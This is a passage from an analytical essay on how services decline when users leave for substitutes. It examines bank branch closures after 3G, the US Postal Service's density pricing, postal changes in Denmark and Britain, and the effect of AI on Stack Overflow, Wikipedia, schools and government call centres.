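Phone companies may have built 3G first in affluent places where branches were doing well, which would hide part of the effect. To get around this, the draft uses lightning as an instrument, because it damages network equipment and slows construction. Within each state, counties with more lightning than the median had about 3.5 percentage points less 3G coverage. If lightning affects branches only by slowing 3G, any difference it makes to branches is due to 3G. Lightning had no detectable effect on branches from 2001 to 2006, before 3G, which supports this assumption.

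Using lightning as an instrument for 3G coverage gives an estimated 27.6% fall in branches, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 50%. This cannot be the effect on a typical county, because it is three times the whole national decline. The estimate is scaled up from a small difference, as a county with 3.5 points less coverage kept only about 1% more branches. The draft suggests that lightning mostly delayed 3G in remote places, where customers and banks may react more strongly. The instrumented estimates also show larger falls in older counties, the reverse of the first result, but they are too imprecise to show which counties lost more. Both methods indicate that 3G led to branch closures, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

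### Charging captive customers more

The draft ranks banks by how many branches they had for each million dollars of deposits in 2007. The quarter with the fewest, which included Discover Bank and ING Bank, cut their branches by 4% once 3G fully covered a county. The others barely cut theirs. The two groups also moved their prices in opposite directions.

Savers pay for a deposit account by accepting a lower interest rate than the bank could earn on the money elsewhere. That gap narrowed by 1.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at the banks that relied least on branches and widened by 1.6 at the rest. On a $25,000 account, the size the draft studies, customers of the first group gained $4.75 a year and customers of the second lost $4. Premise 3, that the provider raises prices or cuts quality, therefore holds for both groups of banks, but the price increase is tiny.

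A bus agency raises its fare because the same fixed cost falls on fewer riders. A bank with captive customers has a different reason to charge more. If it costs c to serve a customer and a fraction s of customers leave for each extra dollar, the most profitable price is

p = c + 1/s

Suppose half of a bank's customers are comfortable with apps, and 20% of them would leave if the monthly charge rose by $1. The other half need a branch, and only 5% of them would leave. On average 12.5% would leave, so the most profitable mark-up is 1/0.125, or $8 a month. If the first half moves to an app-based bank, the most profitable mark-up on the remaining customers rises to 1/0.05, or $20, even though the bank's costs have not changed.

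Ramsey pricing, the economists' rule for utilities, also puts the largest mark-ups on the people who respond least to price. Here a bank does the same to maximise profit, with no shortfall to recover. A subsidy for fixed costs would not lower this price, but a rival branch nearby would. Jiang and colleagues think the cost of running branches also contributed to the price rise, so part of the increase may be ordinary fixed-cost pricing.

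Loan prices diverged in a similar way. Relative to the central bank's rate, mortgage rates fell by 7.3 basis points at a bank with average reliance on branches but rose at banks with many more branches than average. This evidence is weaker, because safer borrowers may have moved to app-based lenders and left the branch banks with riskier ones. That would be the same sorting that ended Harvard's generous health plan.

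Koont (2023) estimates that digital banking lowers average mark-ups on deposits and loans, and that consumers, mainly wealthier ones, receive most of the gain. The number of mortgage lenders serving a county also rose by 2.7% with full 3G coverage, because a bank with an app can lend where it has no branch.

### What older savers lost

The draft also uses the FDIC survey to study people who were "unbanked or underbanked", meaning they had no bank account or had, in the past year, used services such as cheque cashers and payday lenders. Full 3G coverage reduced this group's share by 24.9 percentage points among people under 45 and increased it by 12.6 points among older people. The draft describes the second figure as a 12.6% rise, but 12.6 points is more than half of the 22.4% average. The estimate is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

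The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) found that only 2% of people aged 60 and over had no bank account, compared with 12% of those under 30 and 21% of people with family incomes below $25,000. Any harm to older people as a group therefore comes mostly through worse or more expensive banking, while poor households face a greater risk of having no account. The share of U.S. households without an account fell from 8.2% in 2011 to 4.2% in 2023, and the FDIC links about two-thirds of that fall to changes in household circumstances such as higher incomes.

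To put a money value on the harm, Jiang and colleagues built a structural model of the choices customers and banks make and what each of them values. In the model, younger and older customers choose a bank based on its prices, number of branches and digital quality, or go without one. Two types of bank, one more reliant on branches than the other, decide whether to enter a market, what to charge and how many branches to run. Jiang and colleagues estimated the model on data from just before 3G arrived, then adjusted the quality of digital services and the banks' costs until it reproduced the measured changes in branches, prices and account ownership.

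This table shows how much savers gain or lose, in cents per dollar deposited, from changing one thing at a time in the model. It counts only the effects of what banks did, not the direct benefit of a better app.

| Change in the model | Younger savers | Older savers |
|---|---|---|
| Phones improve both saving and borrowing | +0.95 | −7.06 |
| Phones improve saving only | −0.11 | +0.80 |
| Phones improve borrowing only | +0.95 | −7.55 |
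| Both improve, but banks can change only prices | −0.99 | −2.86 |

The third row shows how one group's switch to mobile banking harms another group. Branches take deposits and make loans, and most mortgage borrowers are fairly young. When they start to borrow by phone, branches earn less from lending, so banks close branches that older savers use for deposits. Older savers lose even though nothing about saving has changed. A bus network has the same weakness if commuters' fares help to pay for a late bus that other people need.

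Branch closures account for about 60% of the loss to older savers, and changes in prices and in which banks stay in the market account for the rest. According to the draft's text, closures explain nearly all of the loss, but in the last row older savers still lose 2.86 cents when banks keep all their branches.

The 7-cent figure is hard to believe. It implies a loss worth about $1,760 to the owner of a $25,000 account, while the change in interest rates costs that person about $4 a year. Most of the difference comes from how the model converts the inconvenience of losing a branch into money. It divides the loss by customers' sensitivity to interest rates, which is very low among older savers. If they were twice as sensitive, which is within the margin of error, the loss would be about half as large. Some older savers may also ignore interest rates out of habit, which the model would treat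 as a willingness to pay a great deal for a branch.

The evidence on bank branches therefore supports premise 6, that captive users end up worse off, but how much worse off is much less well established.

### How many branches have closed

In the United States, closures have slowed sharply. S&P Global's *US banks' branch closure pace further slows in 2023* (2024) gives net losses (closures minus openings) of 2,928 branches in 2021, the highest on record, and 1,409 in 2023. The net loss in 2025 was about 400, according to American Banker's *The more things change*. *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)*, from the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for lending in poorer neighbourhoods, reports 261 openings and 248 closures in that quarter. It was the third quarterly gain in a row, after 17 years without such a run.

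The new branches may not help the people who lost the old ones. Florida and Texas account for about half of the growth in the two fastest-growing regions, while New York, Philadelphia and Detroit are losing branches. NCRC points out that the states gaining branches are largely those that high earners are moving to.

Britain has lost far more of its network. Wilson's *Bank branch closures* reports that the consumer group Which? has counted 6,872 closures since January 2015, or 69% of all branches. Annual closures fell from the 735 that Which? reported for 2021 to 433 in 2025, according to the group's running list, *Bank branch closures* (2017). Only about 3,100 branches were left in August, and the 314 closures scheduled for 2026 still amount to nearly a tenth of those open at the start of the year.

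More than three million British adults regularly rely on in-person banking, according to the Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, which the government commissioned and published in November 2026. The review cites estimates that about 40% of consumers have been unable to use a local in-person service after cutbacks, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed. That would be almost 8% of all consumers. According to the review, the scale of the problem is hard to measure, partly because relatives and carers quietly help people who cannot use an app.

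Small businesses may lose credit when branches close. NCRC's *Bank Branch Closures Slow, But Shifting Demographics Cloud the Picture* reports that small-business lending fell by 22% where branch density fell by 8%. This doesn't show that closures reduced lending, because a struggling town would probably lose both branches and borrowers even if neither caused the other. Better evidence would come from branches that closed for reasons unrelated to the town, such as a merger between two banks with offices on the same street. NCRC also argues that lower-income households depend on branches for cash and face-to-face financial advice. Sakong and Zentefis (2022), cited by Jiang and colleagues, used location data and found that a household's distance from the nearest branch affects how much it uses one.

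### Is this a death spiral?

Premise 2, that costs fall by less than income, is weaker for banks than for gas or rail. A branch's rent and staff cost the same whether 50 or 100 people come in, but a bank can close the branch and save most of that money. A gas utility that loses a fifth of the homes on a street still has to maintain the pipe.

Premise 4, that worse service drives out more users, is plausible. People whose branch closes may switch to the app or to another bank, and either choice takes business from the bank's remaining branches. But none of these studies estimates how many people do this, so the loop gain is unknown. If the loop were strong throughout the United States, branch numbers there could not have grown for three quarters in a row. The loop may be stronger in Britain. Banks there say that fewer people visit branches, but they could also be closing branches before customers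 leave, which would be provider-led withdrawal. The 3G study cannot separate these two explanations, because a faster network both draws customers to the app and makes it easier for a bank to send them there.

Premise 5, that public money does not fill the gap, is true, but it matters less here than it does for buses. The banks in the 3G study raised prices, but not because they were short of money. Public money would help mainly by keeping open branches that banks would otherwise close.

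### Limiting closures or paying people to switch

The draft tested a legal limit on the share of branches that banks may close. In the model, banks raise prices to pay for the branches they must keep. Older savers still gain a lot, because they value branches highly and barely respond to price, while younger savers lose slightly. Total benefit to customers rises as the limit gets stricter. This result depends on the same high monetary value of branches that produced the 7-cent loss.

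Later versions of the paper instead recommend subsidising older savers who take up mobile banking. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2024), a working-paper version, found that this could offset the harm "at minimal cost", and the 2026 version also calls it cost-effective. Such a subsidy reduces the number of captive users rather than preserving the service they depend on. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mobile Banking, a Boon to Many, Disadvantages Those Who Bank at Branches* points out that the problem may also shrink without a subsidy as younger generations age.

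The British review, by contrast, expects a significant minority to need in-person banking for the foreseeable future, though better apps and telephone services could reduce their number. It recommended legally requiring large banks to provide in-person services, and the government has promised legislation, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026).

Subsidizing switching could also hurt people who cannot use an app even with a subsidy, such as some customers with dementia or poor sight. As older savers accept the subsidy and leave the branch, the customers who remain are even less able to switch, so by the mark-up formula the bank can charge them more.

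## Letter post and the duty to serve every address

Most governments place their postal operator under a universal service obligation, a legal duty to serve everyone at a set standard and often at a uniform price. A bank that loses customers can close a branch, but a postal operator usually has to keep covering the same routes, including those to remote farms, when people send fewer letters.

Figures from the United States show how little of the cost disappears when mail volume falls. Robert Taub, vice-chairman of the Postal Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US Postal Service, told Congress that mail volume fell by 30% between 2016 and 2025, while hours worked fell by 2% and the number of addresses grew by 11% (*Taub Written Testimony*, 2026). There are now 170.4 million addresses, according to Postal Times' *USPS issues report to Congress for 2025*. The average address therefore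 gets about 2.1 items per delivery day, down from 3.3. Pay per hour rose by 39% over the same years, so the labour cost of each item nearly doubled. Some of the hours worked went on parcels, so the cost of carrying letters probably falls with volume a little more than these figures imply.

Taub also reports that a single first-class letter sells for 247% more than the costs it causes. About 71 cents of each dollar of postage therefore goes towards costs that no single product causes, such as the carrier's walk between houses. By the bus network formula, the loop gain on such a letter would be about 0.7 times its price elasticity.

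### Twenty years of American mail

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Items carried | Stamp at year end | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 213 billion | 39 cents | $0.9 billion profit |
| 2016 | 154 billion | 47 cents | $5.6 billion loss |
| 2025 | 109 billion | 78 cents | $9.0 billion loss |
| 2026 | about 105 billion | 82 cents | $6.5 billion loss |

The 2026 volume is an estimate based on the changes in letters, advertising and parcels listed in *Postal Service reports $6.5 billion loss for fiscal 2026* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

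Email and online billing caused most of the early decline in mail volume, and the 2008 recession added to it. Volume fell by 28% between 2006 and 2016, while a legal cap held most price rises to inflation and carriers still delivered six days a week. In the mid-1990s Ed Gleiman, then head of the regulator, had told Congress that the Postal Service was "near the precipice" and would soon lose mail to electronic rivals. Taub calls this prescient, but volume did not peak until 2006.

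The Postal Service's losses make the spiral look more advanced than it is. *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery* (Sanders, 2026) puts them at around $120 billion since 2007. Much of that came from a rule, abolished by Congress in 2022, that made the Postal Service prepay its retirees' health care. *The OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Postal Service's Delivering for America Plan* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2026) attributes 69% of the $30.8 billion lost between 2021 and 2025 to costs that managers cannot control, such as pension charges that move with interest rates. Without such items, the 2026 loss was $2.38 billion, or about 3% of revenue.

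### A price rule with the loop built in

In late 2020 the regulator decided that inflation-only price increases were not working and gave the Postal Service two further allowances. One helps pay for pensions, and the other, the density allowance, lets prices rise when mail per address falls.

The Postal Regulatory Commission's *Available Market Dominant Rate Authority* (2026) puts the latest density allowance, the price rise permitted when mail per address falls, at 2.19%. Volume fell by 3.3% in 2025 and addresses grew by 1.1%, so mail per address fell by about 4.4%, and the rule let prices rise by half as much. Higher prices drive away more mail, and the loop gain, the ratio of each further loss to the one before it, is about half the price elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.4, the loop gain is 0.2 and a 10% loss of mail grows to 12.5%. The elasticity would have to exceed 2 for the decline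 to continue without settling, and the inspector general's 2013 study found it below 1.

### Did higher prices speed the fall?

Taub says that the new rules have so far allowed prices for most classes of mail to rise by 44.8%, compared with inflation of 23.1%, and that the Postal Service has used the full allowance. Prices for these classes are therefore about 18% higher after inflation. The inspector general finds that revenue from regulated mail, mainly letters, advertising and periodicals, rose by 9.1% over the first five years of the Postal Service's ten-year plan, while volume fell by 16%.

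In January 2026, the Postal Regulatory Commission's *System for Regulating Rates and Classes for Market Dominant Products* limited the Postal Service to one price rise a year until September 2030. The earlier policy had allowed two a year, and the Commission judged that "things did not go well," according to *Positive Postal News*, a page by the mailing company Midland that welcomes the ruling. Taub warns that higher stamp prices could speed the loss of mail and leave the Postal Service's finances worse. The Postal Service credits price increases with part of its improved result in 2026 and wants the cap removed or reset.

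How much mail the price increases drove away depends on the elasticity of demand, which nobody has measured well for these years. The table shows what would have happened under three assumed elasticities if prices had risen only with inflation.

| Price elasticity | Fall in volume without the extra rises (actual: 16%) | Extra revenue from the rises, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | $5.6 billion |
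| 0.5 | 9% | $3.6 billion |
| 1.0 | 1% | none |

The last row is hard to believe because mail had already been falling by about 3% a year before the extra increases, and nothing suggests that people had stopped moving their bills online. If the true figure lies between the first two rows, the price rises caused between a fifth and a half of the fall and still brought in billions of dollars a year. Both sides can then be partly right, since higher prices reduced the amount of mail but the Postal Service would have lost more money without them.

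The larger financial loss is weak evidence for the regulator's view of prices, because wages and pension charges rose during the same years. The regulator's worry is better founded over a longer period, because a company that moves its customers to online statements is unlikely to go back to paper, and the full response to a price rise may take a decade, as it does with bus fares.

Short-run figures don't help settle this. USPS (2026) reports that from April to June 2026, first-class volume fell by 3.5% as revenue per item rose by 8%. Advertising mail grew by 4.3% over the same months, probably because candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections, even though its revenue per item also rose by almost 8%.

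The regulator has continued to limit price rises since then. In August it refused the Postal Service's request to raise prices in January 2027 with an early density allowance, according to NNA's *Postal Regulatory Commission denies USPS January rate hike request* (2026). In November the Postal Service announced an 11% rise in parcel prices for January but no rise for first-class stamps, according to Phillips's *U.S. Postal Service plans 11% package fuel surcharge for parcels* (2026).

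### What parcels did

Parcels kept the Postal Service's income growing while letters shrank. Revenue from regulated mail fell from $51 billion in 2016 to $46 billion in 2025, and its share of total revenue fell from 73% to 58%, which implies the total rose from about $70 billion to $80 billion. The same carriers delivered both letters and parcels to the same addresses, so online shopping paid for part of the route that letters no longer covered.

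But a dollar of parcel revenue is worth less than a dollar of letter revenue, because a parcel takes more space and handling. Taub describes parcels as profitable but unable to make up for the lost letters. Parcel volume also fell by 5.7% in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *USPS reports 5.7% decline in parcel volumes, $9B loss*, and by another 5.3% in 2026. Revenue per parcel rose by about 11% in 2026, though some of that may reflect a change in the kind of parcel. Raising prices is risky because the Postal Service has no monopoly on parcels, and retailers can switch to another carrier. If the January price increase drives away enough parcels, letter revenue will again have to cover more of the cost of the route.

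### Cash in 2026

The Postal Service came close to running out of money in 2026. It had already borrowed the $15 billion the law allows. USPS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Integrated Financial Plan* forecast that its cash and short-term investments would drop from $14.0 billion to $3.4 billion in a year if it made its year-end payments. Unrestricted cash was down to $4.5 billion on 31 March, according to USPS's *Quarter II, 2026 Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

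By 30 June it had risen to $9.4 billion, according to USPS's *Quarter III, 2026 Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), but little of the increase came from better business. On 9 April the regulator let the Postal Service spend money it had been required to put towards pensions, about $2.4 billion for the year. Restricted cash fell by the same amount between the two reports. The Postal Service also suspended its regular contributions to the main federal pension scheme, which deferred about $2.6 billion by September. Postmaster General David Steiner told senators in June that the Postal Service was "borrowing from our employees' retirement funds".

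Philadelphia's transit agency did much the same when it ran its buses on money meant for repairs. The Postal Service can do this for longer. Sanders reports that it now expects its money to last until at least 2031, but that the fund that pays retirees' health premiums should run out that same year, adding about $6 billion a year to the Postal Service's costs.

### Slower mail and the cost of the duty

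Since 2021 the Postal Service has allowed itself more days to deliver long-distance letters but has still missed its targets. Taub counts 20 of 27 mail categories that fell below target in 2025. Under one cost-saving scheme, trucks make fewer trips to post offices far from a regional sorting centre, so letters posted there can wait overnight. By April 2026 the scheme covered 48% of postal districts, and 68% of those were rural. Nobody has estimated how much of the decline in mail the slower service has caused.

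For households, the delay probably matters more than the price. CBS News' *USPS to raise the price of a Forever stamp to 82 cents* (2026) reports a 41% rise since 2021, from 58 cents. Someone who posts two letters a month pays about $2.50 more a year after inflation. A small firm that posts invoices or a rural patient who gets medicine by mail has more to lose.

The Postal Service's duty to serve everyone has a smaller net cost than its losses might suggest. The regulator estimates that the duty cost $6.6 billion in 2024, including $3.4 billion for delivering six days a week. In return, the Postal Service has a monopoly on carrying letters and on putting anything in a mailbox, which the regulator values at $5.9 billion. That nearly offsets the cost, but the letter monopoly loses value as people send fewer letters.

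Sanders reports that 70% of routes and about 58% of post offices lose money. Steiner says that without help from Congress there will be "drastic changes in the number of post offices". Congress requires six-day delivery but has never said what else the universal service obligation includes. Taub argues that Congress should first define the obligation, including matters such as delivery days, speed and access to post offices, and then work out how to pay for it. He doubts that a higher borrowing limit would do more than postpone the crisis.

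### Denmark stops its state letter service

PostNord, owned by the Danish and Swedish states, delivered its last letter in Denmark on 30 December 2025, ending a service that began in 1624. The service carried about 1.4 billion letters in 2000 and 110 million in 2024. By then the average Danish household received less than one letter a week, while an American address received about a dozen pieces of mail.

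The state had helped to reduce the number of letters. Since 2014 it has sent its own letters, such as tax notices and hospital appointments, to an online mailbox that everyone aged 15 or over must use unless they have an exemption. A new postal act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, ended PostNord's universal service obligation, opened the letter market to competitors and removed letters' exemption from Denmark's 25% VAT. By 2025 PostNord charged 29 kroner (about $4.20) for an ordinary letter.

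PostNord's letter volume fell by about 30% in 2024, much faster than before. The higher price must have contributed, but some letters went to a competitor. Volume had already fallen by almost 90% before the act, so email and the compulsory online mailbox explain nearly all of the decline. The act ended PostNord's duty to serve, so the company could leave the letter market, and it now concentrates on parcels.

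Danes can still send letters. Dao has taken over the service, and carrying letters probably adds little to the cost of its rounds, which newspaper and parcel deliveries already pay for. The law still requires that someone carry letters, so the government would have to appoint another company if Dao gave up. The state also pays for post to small islands and for blind people.

About 270,000 people, or 5% of adults, have an exemption from the online mailbox. Authorities still write to them on paper, and Dao delivers the letters to their homes. Replying has become harder because PostNord has removed its 1,500 red postboxes. People now have to take a letter to a shop that works with Dao or, if they can't easily get there, pay extra for collection from home.

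### Britain trims the duty

Britain has kept its universal service obligation and made it cheaper to meet. Royal Mail carried about 20 billion letters in 2004–05 and fewer than 7 billion in 2023–24. In July 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, allowed it to deliver second-class letters every other weekday and to stop delivering them on Saturdays. Royal Mail must still deliver first-class letters six days a week. Ofcom expected the change to save between £250 million and £425 million a year.

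The savings are limited because carriers still have to pass most doors every day with first-class letters and parcels. Harm to users should be limited too, since a second-class letter could already take three working days. Few people notice if a bank statement arrives a day later, whereas every cut in bus frequency makes passengers wait longer.

Britain also protects captive users by capping the price of a second-class stamp, which was 87p in 2025. Ofcom stopped controlling the first-class price in 2012, and by April 2025 that price had risen from 60p to £1.70, roughly doubling after inflation. People who need speed therefore pay far more towards the network than people who only need a letter to arrive. This arrangement depends on first-class letters arriving faster. Royal Mail delivered about 77% of them on time in 2024–25, against a target of 93%, and Ofcom fined it £21 million.

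## Services where AI is already the substitute

In less than four years, programmers almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer coding questions for free, whereas letter post took decades to decline. They posted about 109,000 questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026.

Stack Overflow is the clearest case so far of people leaving a human-run service for AI, whereas robotaxis have taken too few transit riders to show up in ridership figures. There is much less evidence that losing users to AI has cut a service's income or support, or left its remaining users worse off. This is true of Stack Overflow and of other services where AI is now an alternative, such as Wikipedia, schools and government offices.

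### Stack Overflow

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly question counts from Stack Overflow's public database. The last column shows how fast they were falling.

| Month | New questions | Yearly rate of decline since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | – |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | 7% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 58% |
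| December 2025 | 4,166 | 77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 86% |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and the figures for recent months still change. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave a July count that has since fallen to 1,175. The monthly count may be close to a floor, because people asked 1,019 questions in August and were on course for about 1,000 in October.

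The decline began well before ChatGPT. Developers interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) complain that moderators closed questions for no good reason, and one thinks this had been driving programmers away for years. But if questions had kept falling at 7% a year, the site would have received about 82,000 in September 2026. AI is the only plausible explanation for most of the difference between that and the actual number.

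*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to those sites, and the gap was still widening at the end of the study. The version published in 2024 estimated the fall at 25%.

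*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) casts doubt on estimates of this kind. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit forums that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, personal finance and computer trouble, with 90 hobby forums, where a chatbot has less to replace. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found apparent effects as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Activity in different online communities diverges anyway, so a gap that opens after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

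That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 15% or 25%, but drift of this size cannot explain a 99% fall. The main Reddit comparison also ends in May 2023, when fewer people used chatbots and the chatbots were much worse. Still, it suggests that people do not abandon every source of human advice at the same speed. Someone with a coding question can test whether the answer works, but someone in a dispute with a landlord may want to hear from several people who have been through one.

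Stack Overflow has lost basic questions faster than advanced ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before ChatGPT and about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions also fell sharply. If their shares hold for the whole site, it dropped from about 16,000 a month to 2,200, a fall of 86%, compared with 99% for basic questions.

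The volunteers who answer questions have also withdrawn. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had mostly answered questions before ChatGPT's release wrote fewer answers in the year after it. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, described in The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), found that the most highly rated users withdrew at an accelerating rate.

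This could be a feedback loop like the one on a bus route. Kim and colleagues describe how contributors lose their reason to contribute as other users leave, because they get less help and company in return. Fewer experts would then mean slower or worse answers, which would send more askers to a chatbot. But experts would also write fewer answers if there were fewer questions or if they had started using AI themselves. Neither study separates these explanations, so the strength of the loop is unknown.

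Stack Overflow's income has not obviously fallen along with the number of questions. Prosus, a Dutch company, bought the site for $1.8 billion in 2021 and still owns it. Stack Overflow's chief executive told ITPro that more than 25,000 organisations use its private version for company teams, and that it has data partnerships with Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft, but he gave no sales figures. One developer told ITPro that the site's "biggest value now is as training data for the AI".

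The remaining users still have the archive, and in the first months after ChatGPT, votes suggested that the quality of new posts had not changed. Kim and colleagues found that askers accepted a larger share of the established answerers' replies than before. The people likely to be worse off are those whose problem is too new for the archive and who cannot use a chatbot, for example because their employer forbids it. They now depend on a much smaller group of volunteers. Most programmers can use a chatbot, so there are probably few captive users.

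### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost far fewer readers. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared language editions in countries with and without ChatGPT. It found significant changes in the number of editors in only five languages, and ChatGPT was unavailable in three of those. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers on the same topic with popular articles that did not. Among recently created articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers, and there was weaker evidence that editing fell.

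The larger change came when Google began putting AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. American users got them by default in May 2024, but users in the European Union did not until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used that delay to estimate the effect on Wikipedia's traffic. It compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions, and did the same for a similar number of articles that exist in French, from December 2023 to December 2024.

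Visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if Americans accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by about 13%. The actual American decline is probably smaller, because Google also introduced the feature in other countries during those months.

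The result passes several checks, including a test with a pretend launch date in March 2024, which showed no effect. It is not very robust, though. The English and French versions had already moved apart somewhat before the launch, and a further drift only about a third as large as the biggest earlier one would make the estimate statistically unclear.

Most of the fall in search visits to English Wikipedia that year also occurred in German and French. The average English article received 16% fewer visits per month after May 2024 than before, while the German and French versions lost about 11%. Seasonal changes probably explain some of this shared decline, and chatbots available everywhere may explain some too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and blamed generative AI and social media.

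Wikipedia carries no advertising, so losing a visit does not directly reduce its income. But it depends on unpaid editors and on donations, many of which come from readers who see an appeal on the page. None of the studies above tests whether donations fell. Older evidence suggests that audience size matters to editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and Zhu (2011), who studied China's 2005 block of Wikipedia. Editors outside mainland China could still use the Chinese-language edition, but they cut their contributions by more than 40% on average.

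A block that suddenly removes most of an audience is a much bigger shock than AI Overviews. Search brings 70 to 80% of Wikipedia's traffic, according to industry estimates, so losing 5% of search visits means losing about 4% of all visits. Even if editing fell in proportion, readers would hardly notice at first, because an article stays useful for years after its author leaves. Any spiral would therefore be slow, and readers would notice it mainly as out-of-date pages.

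### Schools

Public schools are much more exposed to a death spiral than Wikipedia, because governments usually fund them per pupil and a half-empty building costs nearly as much to run as a full one. Enrollment in American public schools fell from 50.8 million in autumn 2019 to about 49.5 million in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Falling birth rates and a move to private and home schooling during the pandemic explain most of the decline. When a district closes a school because it has too few pupils, some families may leave the district altogether.

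AI has contributed almost nothing so far to the fall in public school enrollment. The best-known AI-based network is Alpha School, a chain of private schools where software teaches academic lessons for two hours a day and adults called guides motivate the pupils. It has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses (Arshad, 2026, *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*). Even if all of them had come from public schools, they would account for only about 0.1% of the 1.3 million pupils that public schools lost between 2019 and 2023.

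Alpha's results do not yet give other parents a strong reason to follow. Its promise is that pupils learn twice as fast as their peers, and internal data show that only 42% did so in both maths and reading. Among pupils who started in the bottom half nationally in maths, 37% met the goal by winter. Missing such an ambitious target does not mean that Alpha's pupils learn less than they would in a public school, and their parents' wealth makes any comparison difficult. Researchers interviewed by Scientific American consider the science far from settled, according to Randolph, in *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*

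Public money could make AI schools grow faster. Officials in several states, including the mostly conservative Texas State Board of Education, rejected Alpha's applications to run charter schools, which are privately run but publicly funded. Texas still approved Alpha for its new voucher programme, which pays towards private school fees (Churchill, 2026, *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid*). Alpha has quadrupled its Texas campuses, and most of them can take voucher pupils. Public schools lose funding for each pupil who leaves with a voucher, but at Alpha's current size the effect on any district is tiny.

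The two largest US districts have restricted AI. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Some families may leave as a result. One parent at Alpha's New York campus, a venture capitalist, told Fortune that it was "kind of a disservice" for schools not to teach children to use AI well. Other parents may prefer schools without AI. Families had already chosen schools for the year by then, so any response will not appear in enrolment figures until 2027 at the earliest.

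More children now use Alpha's software in public schools than attend Alpha itself. Over 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina use it, and Houston is testing it at two schools. Houston's superintendent said pupils spent more time on the software than planned, at the expense of other activities, but he still wants AI in the district's classrooms. If public schools adopt the software widely, parents will have less reason to pay for a private version, but the pupils who most need a human teacher could get less time with one.

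### Government phone lines and offices

A person who needs food stamps or a state pension cannot get them from a competitor. When a government agency replaces its staff with software, this is provider-led withdrawal, not a death spiral, but it can still leave captive users worse off.

The best-documented case predates generative AI. A report by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes how Indiana changed the way people applied for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Instead of meeting an experienced caseworker, applicants entered their own details online or by phone, faxed their documents to a central office, and spoke to newly hired call-centre staff, who could not keep up with millions of pages of paperwork. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, so the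 spiral involved losing staff rather than users.

Modern chatbots understand questions better than simpler ones with prewritten answers, but they can confidently give wrong answers. New York City's generative AI chatbot for businesses told a journalist that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. The simpler chatbots are more reliable. The state of Georgia found that 30 questions and answers covered the vast majority of what people asked.

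A chatbot that handles most questions still leaves staff with most of the work, because the easy questions are also the quickest. Suppose an office takes 100 calls a day. Seventy are routine and last five minutes each, and 30 are complicated and last 20 minutes each. Staff spend 350 minutes on the routine calls and 600 on the complicated ones. A chatbot that takes all the routine calls removes 70% of the calls but only 37% of the work. If the office then cut its staff by 70%, it would have 285 minutes of staff time for 600 minutes of calls. People with complicated cases would wait much longer, and some would give up. If managers took the drop in calls as a sign of lower demand, they might cut staff again.

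At the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of staff cuts. The agency cut thousands of jobs in 2025, which would probably have lengthened waits even without AI, and has moved many callers to an AI phone agent. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports complaints about staff cuts and long waits, and the commissioner's reply that service is getting much better. Both could be true if simple calls now end sooner while people with complicated claims wait longer. The average waiting time would hide this difference because it combines the two groups.

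### How AI differs from earlier substitutes

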